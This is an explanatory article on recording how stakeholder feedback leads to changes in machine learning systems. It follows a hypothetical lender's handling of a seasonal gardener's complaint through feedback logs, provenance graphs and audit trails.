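# Recording how stakeholder feedback leads to changes in machine learning systems

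## What does it mean to trace a model update back to feedback?

To trace a model update back to feedback is to show, from records people made at the time, which feedback led to which change in a machine learning system. Such a system is software whose behaviour comes more from patterns in data than from hand-written rules, and organisations sometimes change theirs many times a year. Feedback includes customer complaints, error reports from staff, advice from regulators and users' clicks on a thumbs-down button, whether or not anyone asked for it. Tracing requires a feedback record, which states what feedback came in, what the organisation decided, what it changed and what effect the change had. It also requires trace links, which are stored references from one item to another, such as from a complaint to the version of a dataset that somebody altered because of it.

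In a hypothetical example, a landscape gardener who earns most of her money between April and October applies for a loan in February to replace her van. The lender's model estimates income from the last three months of deposits in an applicant's bank account, and these are the months when she earns the least. The model gives her a low score, and the lender refuses the loan. She writes to complain that the lender judged her annual income by her winter earnings. In May, the lender deploys a new version of the model.

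Suppose a stranger with access to the lender's files, but no memory of these events, wants to know whether the letter influenced the new version. The order of events is weak evidence. The lender may retrain its model every quarter regardless of the letters it receives, or the May version may be a response to a rise in fraud or a new supplier of bank data. Even if the new version uses twelve months of deposits instead of three, as the gardener would have wanted, an analyst may have proposed that change the previous autumn. To learn more, the stranger needs at least the letter, with its date and a reference to the refusal and to the model version that produced the score. The file should also hold a note of who read the letter and what they decided, an entry for the change that points back to that decision, and the scores that the old and new versions give to her application and to others like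 it. A lender might well have all of these except the link from the change to the decision, and without that link the stranger can only guess from the dates.

### The pipeline and the people around it

The machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that produce and run a model, from collecting data through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for logging what stakeholders asked for and what came of it, divides the pipeline into data collection, model development and deployment. Developers may have to go back to an earlier stage, as in the gardener's case. She met the problem at deployment, but it was caused by someone's choice during development to use three months of deposits, and perhaps also by the data collected earlier, if the lender's past borrowers included few seasonal workers. The person who opens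 her letter probably does not work with the person who could fix the model.

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a system. The loan officer who looks at the score is a user. The gardener is an affected non-user, because whether she gets her van depends on the score, but she never operates the system and may not know it exists. Barker and colleagues put both under "end users". It is better to separate them because they have different ways to give feedback. The officer may have an on-screen button for reporting errors, while the gardener has to write a letter. Other people may also speak for her. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city assess claims for welfare benefits. The tool applies written rules and does not learn from data, but the people around it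 have much the same roles. Besides municipal staff, the study involved civil society organisations and ombudsmen, the public mediators who take up citizens' disputes with the city.

Barker and colleagues distinguish model updates from ecosystem updates, and the lender could respond to the letter with either. A model update changes the training data, the training objective, or the model's parameters or architecture. The lender could add more seasonal workers to the data, penalise errors on them more heavily during training, or replace the three-month income figure with a twelve-month one. An ecosystem update changes something around the model, such as its interface, documentation, permitted uses or human oversight. For example, the lender could ask applicants for a tax return, or send every application with irregular deposits to a loan officer. The stranger may therefore be looking for the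 letter's effect in the wrong place. It is quite possible that the May version had nothing to do with the gardener, and that her letter led in March to a new instruction for loan officers, which does not appear in any list of model versions.

The stranger might be an auditor from inside or outside the organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal audits as checks of quality and compliance by an organisation's own team, often before deployment. Outsiders find these audits less credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. External auditors include independent firms, researchers, civil society groups and, in the European Union, the bodies that member states designate to assess high-risk systems. They depend much more on what the file contains than internal auditors, who can at least ask colleagues about any gaps.

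### Four claims in one sentence

Imagine that the lender now announces: "We listened to applicants with irregular incomes and improved our model." The sentence runs together four claims.

1. The lender received the feedback.
2. Somebody with the power to act on it considered it.
3. The feedback prompted a change.
4. The change solved the problem.

An automatic reply with a ticket number shows that feedback was received, but not that anyone considered it. Evidence of consideration has to include the person or committee who decided, the decision and the reason. The decision can properly be to change nothing. For example, the lender might check its past loans and find that people with deposits like the gardener's default far more often, even when it counts a full year of income. If it keeps the model, records that finding and tells her, it has considered her complaint as fully as if it had rebuilt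 the model.

It is harder to establish that a complaint prompted a change, because "prompted" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, the people who decided on the change gave the complaint as one of their reasons at the time. In the strong sense, they would not have made the change without it. A good file can support the weak claim but seldom the strong one, since the lender may have considered the gardener's letter alongside an analyst's memo and a regulator's hint, and nobody can rerun the meeting without the letter.

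Whether the problem went away is independent of the other three. A routine retraining on newer loans could raise the gardener's score even if nobody had read her letter. Conversely, the lender could switch to twelve months of deposits because of her letter, and her score might hardly change because the model also lowers applicants' scores for any month without income. A fix can also stop working in a later version of the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which people at a public consultation notice that generated pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The maintainers change the prompt template and add a check on the output, and the system passes a test based on the complaint, but the next version of the model fails the same test.

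### Why the usual documents do not contain the link

Much of the documentation now used in machine learning goes back to three proposals from 2018. One of them, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany a released model, giving its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. The card has fields for the model's version, how it differs from earlier versions, and an address for sending comments, but no field for what happened to those comments. This omission is a little odd, because the paper's own case for model cards begins with feedback. According to the paper, systematic errors in commercial systems were discovered only after the systems were in use and the people they harmed spoke up. Its example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed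 to detect her face.

Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) explicitly ruled out the use discussed here, saying they did not intend datasheets "for data provenance or version tracking". Provenance is the recorded history of where something came from and what went into it. The final version, from 2021, includes questions on maintenance, such as whether there is a list of errors, who will update the dataset, how often, and how users will hear of updates, but it has no question about who asked for an update.

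*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) came closest to making updates traceable to feedback. Arnold and colleagues modelled their FactSheets on the declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard. They wanted auditors to be able to find out which version of a service was running at any past time, what feedback it had received and what had triggered each retraining. But their questions for suppliers about trained models covered how the models were trained, when and how often they were updated, and how much performance changed, but not what triggered the updates. One of their sample FactSheets, for a fictitious fingerprint service, shows the consequence. The supplier admits that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labour, offers them no means of redress, and plans to train version 1.8 on images from its customers. If version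 1.8 then worked better for labourers, someone comparing the two versions' FactSheets could see the improvement but not whether a labourer's complaint had led to it.

All three formats describe a single point in time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to follow a system over time. It proposes a document that developers keep revising, with a changelog of when they made each update and why. The reason can be anything, though, and the template doesn't require a reference to a particular piece of feedback. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), documentation in actual use often isn't updated when the model changes, and many publishers number the documentation's versions haphazardly or not at all.

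Experiment trackers store the settings, data and results of each training run, and version control stores each successive state of the code. A developer can also add a complaint number beside a change. But these tools serve developers' needs, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) finds that the resulting records often omit who approved a change and why. In the paper's hypothetical example, a customer complains that a bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers must search experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads to work out which version was running and who had approved it. Even the engineers may not know. In one of only three interviews, a practitioner told Barker and colleagues that technical staff comparing two versions of a model often had no idea why those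 versions existed.

Complaint systems hold the letter, the reply and the date the case closed, but usually nothing about the model. In their hazard analysis of the Dutch welfare tool, de Troya and colleagues describe a scenario in which staff handle complaints one at a time without aggregating them, so nobody requests a change to the tool and it is not updated. Each citizen may get a correct answer while the fault remains in the tool. A complaints department that only corrects individual decisions can manage without linking complaints to the model. Omitting that link is harder to defend where providers use feedback to refine their models, which *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes as part of how generative AI products now work.

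Someone outside the organisation who complains about a model may be unable to tell whether the model has changed at all, let alone whether it changed because of their complaint. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The study covers only what outsiders can see, and the companies may keep excellent records internally.

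### Accuracy, responsiveness and consultation for show

Tracing an update matters even if the May version is more accurate than the last, because the gardener may not have benefited. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year, 200 of them with seasonal incomes, and the model errs on half of the 200 and on 4 per cent of the rest. That makes 100 errors plus 392, for an accuracy of 95.1 per cent. One possible update removes every error on seasonal workers, which leaves 392 errors. Another does nothing for them but cuts the error rate on everyone else from 4 per cent to 3, which leaves 394. The lender can report an accuracy of 96.1 per cent in either case.

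Real cases can be as lopsided. Gebru and colleagues cite tests of three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to a third of darker-skinned women. In lending, there is the further problem that a lender never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals tend to be missing from its measured accuracy, and a complaint may be the only sign of them.

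Responsiveness is the degree to which an organisation considers feedback and acts on it where action is warranted. It is a property of the organisation rather than the model, so accuracy figures, however good, are not evidence of it. Even a long list of changes made on request is evidence only if the reasons are on file, because not all feedback warrants action. For example, a lender that raised the score of everyone who wrote in would soon be lending to people who cannot repay.

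The link also matters when the organisation itself asked for feedback. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most of the projects consulted people on narrow implementation details and left the main design decisions to the developers. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in the wider literature, where expert institutions define the problem, choose the measures and control updates, while the public gives feedback but has no right to decide. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the term "participation-washing" for inviting people in without giving them real power or following up on what they say. Without a record connecting what participants said to what the developers then did, outsiders cannot easily tell participation-washing from serious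 participation.

With a record they can tell more, but they still have to check what the participants were allowed to change. For example, the lender could invite twenty seasonal workers to choose between two wordings of its refusal letter and adopt the one they prefer. Its files would then contain a complete record of the feedback, the decision, the change and the effect, but the model would still estimate the workers' income from three months of winter deposits.

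## What should a feedback record contain?

The first template for this purpose is the FeedbackLog, which Barker and colleagues presented in 2023 as an addition to documents such as model cards. They wanted a log that was complete, that a team could start at any stage of a project, and that took little effort to keep. Completeness conflicts with ease of upkeep, because every extra field takes more work to fill in.

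### The template, field by field

A FeedbackLog opens with a starting point, which describes the data, models and performance metrics before the developer consults anyone. The lender in the gardener's case might write that it trains the model on five years of its own loans, estimates income from three months of deposits, and judges the model by how well the scores predict default. The log closes with a final summary under the same three headings, so a reader can compare the pipeline before and after all the updates.

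The records come in between, one for each exchange with a stakeholder, although a developer who consults many people for the same reason may put them all in one record. Each record has four parts. In the elicitation part, the developer names the stakeholder, gives the reason for asking them, and describes what they saw, such as some predictions or a prototype, because people can only comment on what they see. If the lender showed seasonal workers only the model's overall accuracy, their silence about winter deposits would mean little. The feedback part holds the stakeholder's answer. The incorporation part is a table of the updates the developer considered. In the summary, the developer explains in plain language which updates were adopted and what they achieved.

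The incorporation table has five columns. Suppose the lender had consulted some seasonal workers and they had raised the gardener's objection. Its table might look like this:

| Which update? | Where? | When? | Why? | Effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate income from twelve months of deposits | Parameter space (input features) | Model development | Covers a full working year | Of 60 past seasonal borrowers who repaid, the model would refuse 14 instead of 31 |
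| Penalise errors on seasonal workers more heavily | Loss function | Model development | Needs no new data | Scores vary widely from one training run to the next |
| Send applications with irregular deposits to a loan officer | Ecosystem | Deployment | Catches cases the model still gets wrong | Not yet measured |

Under "Where?", the developer names the part of the pipeline that the update alters. "When?" is for a stage of the pipeline, and practitioners who tried the template wrote entries such as "Training" and "Early Development Stage". The template has no field for a date, so a reader has to rely on the layout of the log for the order of events. Under "Why?", the developer explains why they chose the update, and under "Effect?", they record how it changed the metrics in the starting point. Barker and colleagues advise developers to try updates one at a time where possible, because otherwise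 nobody can tell which of them helped. They concede that some effects, such as those on trust or accessibility, are hard to measure.

The template accepts both model updates and ecosystem updates. The loss function in the lender's table is the formula that training minimises, and Barker and colleagues use "parameter space" to mean the model's architecture and input features. They count changes to who is accountable for the system and how it is deployed as ecosystem updates. For example, if nobody can remove a risk from the model, the developer might make a named person responsible for watching for it, or specify how much expertise the system's human overseer needs.

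Barker and colleagues wanted developers to log changes to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model, as well as changes to data and parameters. That was sensible, because many products now consist largely of software and instructions around a model. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a team responded to 107 pieces of feedback on an assistant that works inside electronic health records. The team rewrote prompts, restructured some of the software, taught customers to configure it properly and switched to another speech-to-text provider, none of which would appear in a log limited to datasets and loss functions.

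### Rejected options and reasons for doing nothing

The lender's table includes an update that the lender tried and dropped, the heavier penalty for errors on seasonal workers. Without that row, a reader could not tell whether the lender chose the twelve-month figure because it worked best or because nobody had thought of anything else. The row is also useful to the lender's staff. One practitioner told Barker and colleagues that a log could serve as a repository of past mistakes and solutions. A rejected option may also work later, for instance if the lender's data come to include enough seasonal workers for the heavier penalty to give stable scores.

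If the developer rejects every option for responding to feedback, only the recorded reason shows that the feedback was considered and not lost. Barker and colleagues therefore regard the justification as even more important when a developer decides not to act. The reason should be one that somebody can check. "Not feasible" doesn't help the stakeholder or an auditor, but if the reason cites a loan default rate, an auditor can compare that rate with the loan files.

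The template is awkward for rejected updates, however, because the "Why?" column is for the reason the developer selected an update. In one of the practitioners' logs, for an asthma chatbot, the team considered fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small new dataset. They decided against it, but the "Why?" entry gives the reason in its favor, that the model would take in new information. The reader has to guess why they rejected it from the "Effect?" column, which mentions unstable training results. A sixth column for the decision would solve the problem and add one word per row. Software engineers already record something similar in architecture decision records, which are short notes on the context, content and consequences of a design decision. *One Size Fits All?* (2026), an experiment comparing templates for such notes, includes a sample with a line for the decision's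 status.

### Three logs from practice

Barker and colleagues gave a blank template to three practitioners, who each filled it in for their own project. One project was a national healthcare provider's online service for patients with chlamydia. Patients answer multiple-choice questions, and a model determines from their answers whether they are eligible for treatment. Mistakes can be dangerous because some treatments are unsafe for people who are pregnant or have certain allergies.

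The team consulted patients, sexual health clinicians and health psychologists, and later showed them the questions and the decision tree. They said that people from vulnerable groups, filling in the form alone, might misread a question or not know the answer. A patient who must answer "yes" or "no" about an allergy she has never heard of will probably guess. The team therefore added "I don't know" as an answer to some questions. It leads to a help screen and, in some cases, a request to ring an expert helpline. The table lists the location of this update as "Forms and Decision Charts", the stage as early development, and the reason as keeping unsure patients from choosing a misleading answer. It lists the effect as "To be measured, but expect fewer false negatives".

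The team rightly did not claim an effect they had not measured. But the template has no field for who will measure it or by when, so the promise is easily forgotten. The starting point of the same log contains an obvious measure, a count of how often people misunderstood each question in user testing. The prediction about false negatives is also a little puzzling. The log compares the model's prescriptions with those of clinicians, so a false negative is presumably a patient whom the model wrongly denies treatment. The danger that prompted the consultation was the opposite error, treating somebody who is pregnant or allergic. The new answer may well reduce both errors, but whoever completes the entry should count both.

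The log also has a single record for patients, clinicians and psychologists, and the feedback part does not attribute the warning to any of them. An auditor could not tell from this entry whether patients had influenced the service.

The asthma log covers a WhatsApp chatbot that a national healthcare body was developing to help patients manage their asthma and to predict attacks. The team consulted only clinicians. A clinician first acted out a consultation, which gave the team a list of questions the chatbot had to be able to answer. The team then asked what clinicians would like to ask and explain if appointments were longer, and added that basic information to the training data. This second request was a good one, because a chatbot isn't limited by appointment length. The recorded effects look more definite than those in the sexual-health log, such as the claim that the model "reliably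 provides complete answers". But according to the log's starting point, the project had no statistical metric yet, and the log contains no figures, so readers can't check what "reliably" meant. It is also unclear from the log why changing the training data worked the second time, when the fine-tuning the team had considered earlier gave unstable results.

The third log is for a large streaming platform's recommendations. Barker and colleagues present it as an example of capturing end users' needs, but the people consulted were machine learning engineers and data scientists. They objected that the metrics they looked at, how often viewers clicked on recommendations and how much of each programme they watched, were inadequate because a viewer who gave up halfway through a film would count as a success. The platform then added "like" and "dislike" buttons and fed the answers into the model.

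This is a reasonable inference by the staff about what viewers want, and the buttons let viewers express it themselves. But a reader who saw only the summary, which describes what users gained, might assume that some users had asked for it. The log also reports the effect as more clicks and more watch time, although the feedback was that these don't show whether people enjoyed what they watched. A better entry would have included another measure, such as the share of recommended programmes that viewers went on to like.

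### Who keeps the log, and how much work it is

The evidence that the template works is thin. It consists of interviews with three practitioners, their three logs, and a demonstration log that Barker and colleagues filled in for a hypothetical image-recognition project. They found the practitioners (a developer, an engineering manager and a user experience researcher) through their own personal and professional networks. The practitioners' logs came from unfinished projects and lack final summaries, so no practitioner completed the whole template. Barker and colleagues also kept confidential details of the models out of the logs and warn that real logs may be longer and messier. They did not report asking any of the stakeholders in the logs whether the entries were fair, or asking an auditor to use them.

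All three interviewees expected one person to own each system's log. Depending on the project, this might be a product manager, an analyst or someone in the interviewees' own roles. The owner would need information from colleagues, such as whether an update is technically feasible, and two interviewees thought chasing people for it could be a nuisance. They still agreed that future audits would require detailed logs for many systems.

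For a small round of feedback, one practitioner thought it was enough for an analyst to fill in the log afterwards. When more people took part, the practitioners preferred to fill it in during the process, so that everybody could refer to the same document. Another reason to fill it in early is that someone who writes the entry afterwards already knows which update succeeded, and this may change how they remember the reasons for choosing it.

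The question of who should be able to read and change a log also came up in the interviews. Barker and colleagues suggest letting as many people as possible inside the organisation read it and as few as possible edit it. That would help the lender's staff, but the gardener still could not see her own entry. Two practitioners worried about how to organise and find entries in a large company, where many teams would keep logs on many models. Barker and colleagues planned to add search and links between logs in a later version.

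They also built a prototype tool to reduce the work. It has a web form for feedback and ecosystem updates, and a command-line program for model updates. Developers describe each model update in a comment in the source code, so they don't have to describe it again elsewhere. The program reads these comments and prints a checklist that labels each piece of feedback as complete or to do. The first version worked only with Python code. The "complete" label shows only that a developer has recorded an update, which may not have solved the problem. The published screenshots also have no label for feedback that the developer considered and declined, so it would presumably stay on the to-do list or be marked as complete.

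The work of keeping records is a problem for documentation in general. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners because it was still unclear how people should fit the many existing frameworks into their work. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten, found that only 7 per cent used any supporting tools when they involved stakeholders. A template that needs a new tool and a diligent owner is therefore less likely to be adopted.

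Short notes made during the work may be the easiest solution. *Applying SHAPR in AI-Assisted Research Software Development* (2026) describes a case study of building a share-trading system, in which quick notes reduced documentation effort and information loss, and ChatGPT helped turn them into structured documents. This is one case with no comparison group, but the method would suit feedback records. A language model can draft a tidy entry from rough notes within seconds, but it cannot supply the lender's reason for rejecting an option unless somebody wrote it down, and a plausible invented reason would be worse than a blank.

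### When nobody asked for the feedback

Every record in a FeedbackLog begins with the developer's request for feedback, but nobody asked the gardener for her letter. Somebody at the lender who tried to log it would have nothing to enter under the first heading, elicitation, because nobody had consulted her or chosen what to show her. They could leave that part blank, or they could wait until her letter led to a consultation with seasonal workers and log that instead, which would give the lender credit for asking.

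This gap matters most for affected non-users, because companies seldom consult them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* found that companies rarely involved people who brought them no direct commercial benefit, and mostly let stakeholders assess a system rather than shape it. The practitioners in that study may have been unusually interested in involving stakeholders, so ordinary practice could be worse. A log of only the feedback that developers requested will leave out people they didn't think to ask, whose complaints are likely to contain information the developers don't have.

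Another weakness is that the developer writes the whole record, including the part meant to give the stakeholder's views. The developer chooses which remarks to enter, how to phrase them and which effects to report. Barker and colleagues imagine a later version of their tool in which stakeholders enter feedback themselves. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that outside assessors examine a system's data, models and results and interview its stakeholders, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. An assessor could use these interviews to compare the developer's summary with what people remember saying. But complaints arrive all year and assessments are only occasional, so the record itself should preserve the complainant's words.

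No organisation appears to have published an account of using the template since 2023, though some may use it internally. Nobody appears to have extended it to complaints. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* does not cite it, even though a co-author of FeedbackLogs led the study. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* doesn't cite it either, but it proposes a ledger that records an identifier, a date and the contributor's role for each contribution, and accepts an incident report as a starting point.

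Some developers publish something like a complaint record without a template. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) reports on a chatbot for health-service staff that its developers tested in real use for four months. A table in the paper lists the 14 responses that received negative feedback, with the user's role, the request and an analysis of what went wrong. Six of the requests were for things the system could not do. For example, several practice managers wanted to add or edit a user account, and the developers then updated the system to support such requests. This clearly links particular users to a particular change, but the table has no column for when the feedback arrived, who decided on the update, or whether anybody told the practice managers about it.

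A complaint record needs at least five fields that FeedbackLogs lack. They can take the place of the elicitation part, and the rest of the record can stay as it is. For the gardener's letter, the lender might fill them in as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Receipt date | 24 February |
| Identifier | C-0187 |
| Triage decision | 3 March: reassess her application; refer the three-month income estimate to the modelling team, as it probably affects other seasonal workers |
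| Person responsible | The head of credit modelling, by name |
| Reply sent | 17 March: result of the reassessment, and a promise to write again by 30 June about the income estimate |

The receipt date lets a reader compare the date of the complaint with the dates of later updates and see how long the gardener waited. Later entries can refer to the identifier, which also lets the lender keep the gardener's name in a separate file. That would help with Barker and colleagues' worry that logs may reveal who gave the feedback.

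Each problem should have its own identifier, even if several arrive in one letter. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* found that some products let users report only one issue per interaction. Others required users to pick a category from a list even when none fitted. The lender should therefore keep the gardener's own words and store its classification of them separately. In many of the products, users could not edit or withdraw feedback they had sent by mistake, so a complaint record should allow corrections.

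Triage is the first decision about what kind of problem a complaint describes and who should deal with it. The lender has to decide whether to reassess the gardener's application, look for a fault in the model, do both, or do neither. If the triage entry covers only her application, staff may settle complaints one by one while any fault in the model remains, as in the hazard scenario de Troya and colleagues described for the Dutch welfare tool.

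Software teams already routinely name a person responsible for each problem. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) describes how they use programs called issue trackers to assign each problem to a team member and a planned release, and then to discuss, resolve, test and close it. A lender could keep its complaint records in an issue tracker instead of buying something new. It would still need a field for the reply, because developers can close an issue without telling the person who reported it.

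In its design advice for AI products, Microsoft recommends that developers consider how to tell users that their feedback has arrived and how the company will use it. *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), devotes a phase of consultation to communicating the consultation's impact. A reply also lets the person who gave the feedback check the record. If the lender's letter restates the complaint as staff understood it, the gardener can object that she was writing about her winter deposits, not the size of the loan. She also has a dated copy, which an auditor can compare with the lender's files.

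The lender should attach the refusal, the data behind it and the model version as soon as the letter arrives. Complainants often leave out details that developers need, and asking for them later is unreliable. *FeedAIde* (2026) cites research on app-store reviews in which about 45 per cent of developers' responses asked for more information, and another study in which many users never answered follow-up questions about bugs they had reported. The gardener could not supply the model version even if asked, because the lender never told her what it was.

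## How can records be linked and protected from alteration?

The lender holds records of the gardener's complaint in several systems, from the complaints system to the modelling team's tools. Each system uses its own identifiers, so an auditor can connect the records only if the lender stores links between them. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody altered the records later, because the organisation that keeps them is usually the one under scrutiny.

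### Records as a graph

Linked records form a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and the connections between them. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for graphs that describe where things came from. One of PROV's core documents, W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), defines three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a letter, a dataset or a version of a model. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an entity or activity. The links also have types. If the lender trains version 8 of its model, it can record that the training run "used" a certain dataset, that version 8 "was generated by" the run, and that version 8 "was a revision of" version 7.

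W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example that resembles an auditor's work. A blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the chart's provenance and follows the links back to regional totals, and from there to a government dataset and a list of regions. She also finds that the same man added up the totals and drew the chart. If he corrects the chart, the new version gets its own node, so the faulty one stays in the record.

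Betty wants to know where a product came from, and the gardener wants to know what happened to something she sent in. The Participation Ledger, which Rashid Mushkani proposes in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, builds on PROV to answer both questions. A contribution is anything a participant supplies, from an image label to an incident report. Whoever enters a change to the system must cite the contributions that motivated it and the artifacts it alters, meaning particular versions of a dataset, model, set of prompts or policy. The change also needs at least one test based on the participants' concern. Each time somebody runs the test on an artifact, they record the result as an evaluation run.

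The entry for a contribution also records the terms on which the person gave it. In a sample entry, a resident with the pseudonym P12 supplies a prompt for pictures of an accessible waterfront park. P12 receives 50 Canadian dollars and agrees that the prompt can be used for research and design and stored for three years. Another participant might let the developer test a model with a prompt but not train one on it.

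Vouchers and credits are the ledger's most unusual features. A voucher is a recorded request from an authorised steward, often a community organisation, to pause one of the system's capabilities or put conditions on its use. In the waterfront example, a later version of the model fails the accessibility test, so the steward issues a voucher to pause image generation until the maintainers fix the fault and the model passes the test again. In the lender's case, a farmworkers' union might ask for a pause in automatic refusals of people with irregular deposits. A voucher is binding only if the organisation running the system has agreed to obey it, in a contract or in its own release procedure. This is a lot to ask of a private lender, but a city could require it when buying a system.

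A credit records that a contribution has proved useful again, for instance when a test from a workshop catches a fault in a new version. The organisation decides what a credit is worth, and can award it to a group or to someone known only by a pseudonym. People might submit trivial tests to collect credits, so Mushkani suggests capping credits and awarding them only for tests that stay in use over several releases and affect whether a version passes.

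Mushkani has specified the ledger and checked sample entries against a schema, a formal description of the fields each entry must have. The check shows that the format can hold the information. Nobody has yet tried the ledger in a deployment, so it is not known whether busy staff would enter the information or whether a developer would obey a voucher.

The design also lacks a node for decisions, even though each change must cite the decisions behind it. If the lender decided to keep its model, there would be no change to attach the reason to. The gardener's letter would have nothing linked to it in the graph, just like a letter that nobody had opened. An organisation that adopts the ledger should add a node for decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

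The link between a complaint and a decision needs its own type as well. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, PROV can only weakly express that one thing triggered another, and it cannot directly express that one item supports or contradicts another. But PROV lets users define more specific terms. The lender could define "cites as a reason", which is about as much as the people making an entry can know. Mushkani similarly describes the ledger's influence links as records of what maintainers claim to have changed in response to a contribution.

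### Audit trails

The Participation Ledger starts from what participants contribute, whereas the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose for large language models starts from the engineers' side. It is a chronological log that runs from the choice of a base model to the handling of incidents. Most of it would suit a credit model equally well.

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code inside the engineers' tools write an entry for events such as the start of a training run or a change of settings in the live system. Staff enter human decisions themselves, because software can't observe a committee's reasons. They can log an approval, a risk waiver (permission to depart from a standard control, under stated conditions) or an attestation, such as a statement that a dataset's licence allows its use. Each of these entries names the person who decided and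 gives the reason, the scope and any supporting documents. The store layer keeps all the entries in an append-only log, meaning that people can add entries but are not meant to change earlier ones. The use layer has programs that let an auditor check that the log is intact, pick out the history of one model, or export part of the log.

When an organisation records approvals and waivers in the same sequence as the technical events they concern, a program can check some rules automatically. For example, if every deployment requires prior approval, the program can list deployments that were approved only afterwards or not at all.

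Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the numbers of the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, two codes that protect the log from tampering, and an optional signature. It has no field for a complaint or for links to other events. Entries are linked if they share a model, dataset or deployment number. The log can therefore show which version of the chatbot recommended the mortgage and who approved it, but not whether the customer's complaint led to the next version.

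Ojewale and colleagues let organisations add their own required fields. The lender could use this to require a complaint number, or "none", for every change. It could also require each entry to list the earlier entries it depends on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) does this for conclusions that people reach with the help of AI, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the documents behind it.

The modelling team probably already has identifiers for its datasets and models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names MLflow, DVC and Weights & Biases as tools that supply them. With DVC, for instance, a version number for the code also identifies the exact contents of every data file that went into a model. But *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that most machine learning tools write provenance in proprietary formats. A lender that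 uses several of them may therefore need a converter such as MLflow2PROV, which turns MLflow's records into a PROV graph.

If the lender buys its model from a supplier, part of the history will be in the supplier's log, which the supplier may refuse to share. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The lender's auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed, but could not read the supplier's reasons.

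Ojewale and colleagues have written a small software library that implements part of the design. They leave the question of how auditors would use such a log to later studies.

### The gardener's complaint in eight entries

With a few extra fields, the lender can combine the ledger's typed links with the audit trail's single log. Suppose it decides to estimate income from twelve months of deposits. Its log might contain these entries:

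| No. | Date | Entry | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February | Complaint C-0187 arrives, about a refusal based on model version 7 | Concerns version 7 |
| 2 | 3 March | Triage: refer the three-month income estimate to the modelling team, as it probably affects other seasonal workers | Responds to 1 |
| 3 | 27 March | The head of credit modelling decides to use twelve months of deposits | Follows from 2; cites 1 and an analyst's memo as reasons |
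| 4 | 10 April | Dataset version 31, with twelve months of deposits | Carries out 3 |
| 5 | 24 April | Model version 8 | Trained on 4; revises version 7 |
| 6 | 30 April | Test on 60 past seasonal borrowers who repaid: version 8 refuses 14, version 7 refused 31 | Tests 5; based on 1 |
| 7 | 7 May | The credit committee approves version 8 | Approves 5; relies on 6 |
| 8 | 12 May | Version 8 goes live | Deploys 5; authorised by 7 |

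An auditor who starts from the complaint (entry 1) finds that the triage, the decision and the test link to it. Entry 4 links to the decision, entry 5 links to entry 4, and entry 8 links to entry 5. The complaint therefore contributed to version 8, which went live 77 days after the letter arrived.

The auditor also searches backwards from the version that went live on 12 May, following its links through the model, the dataset and the decision. This search leads to both the gardener's letter and the analyst's memo, which the search from the complaint missed. Someone who searched only from the complaint might credit the gardener with the whole change. This risk arises when a company lists improvements that customers asked for, so an auditor should search in both directions.

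An auditor can also learn from where a search stops. If no later entry links to a complaint, the lender either lost it or ignored it. If the search ends at a decision to keep the model, with a reason, somebody considered the complaint. If the modelling team had entered dataset 31 without linking it to the March decision, the complaint and version 8 would be connected only through the test. An auditor could see that the lender had tested version 8 because of the gardener's complaint, but would have to guess from the dates whether the decision had led to the new dataset.

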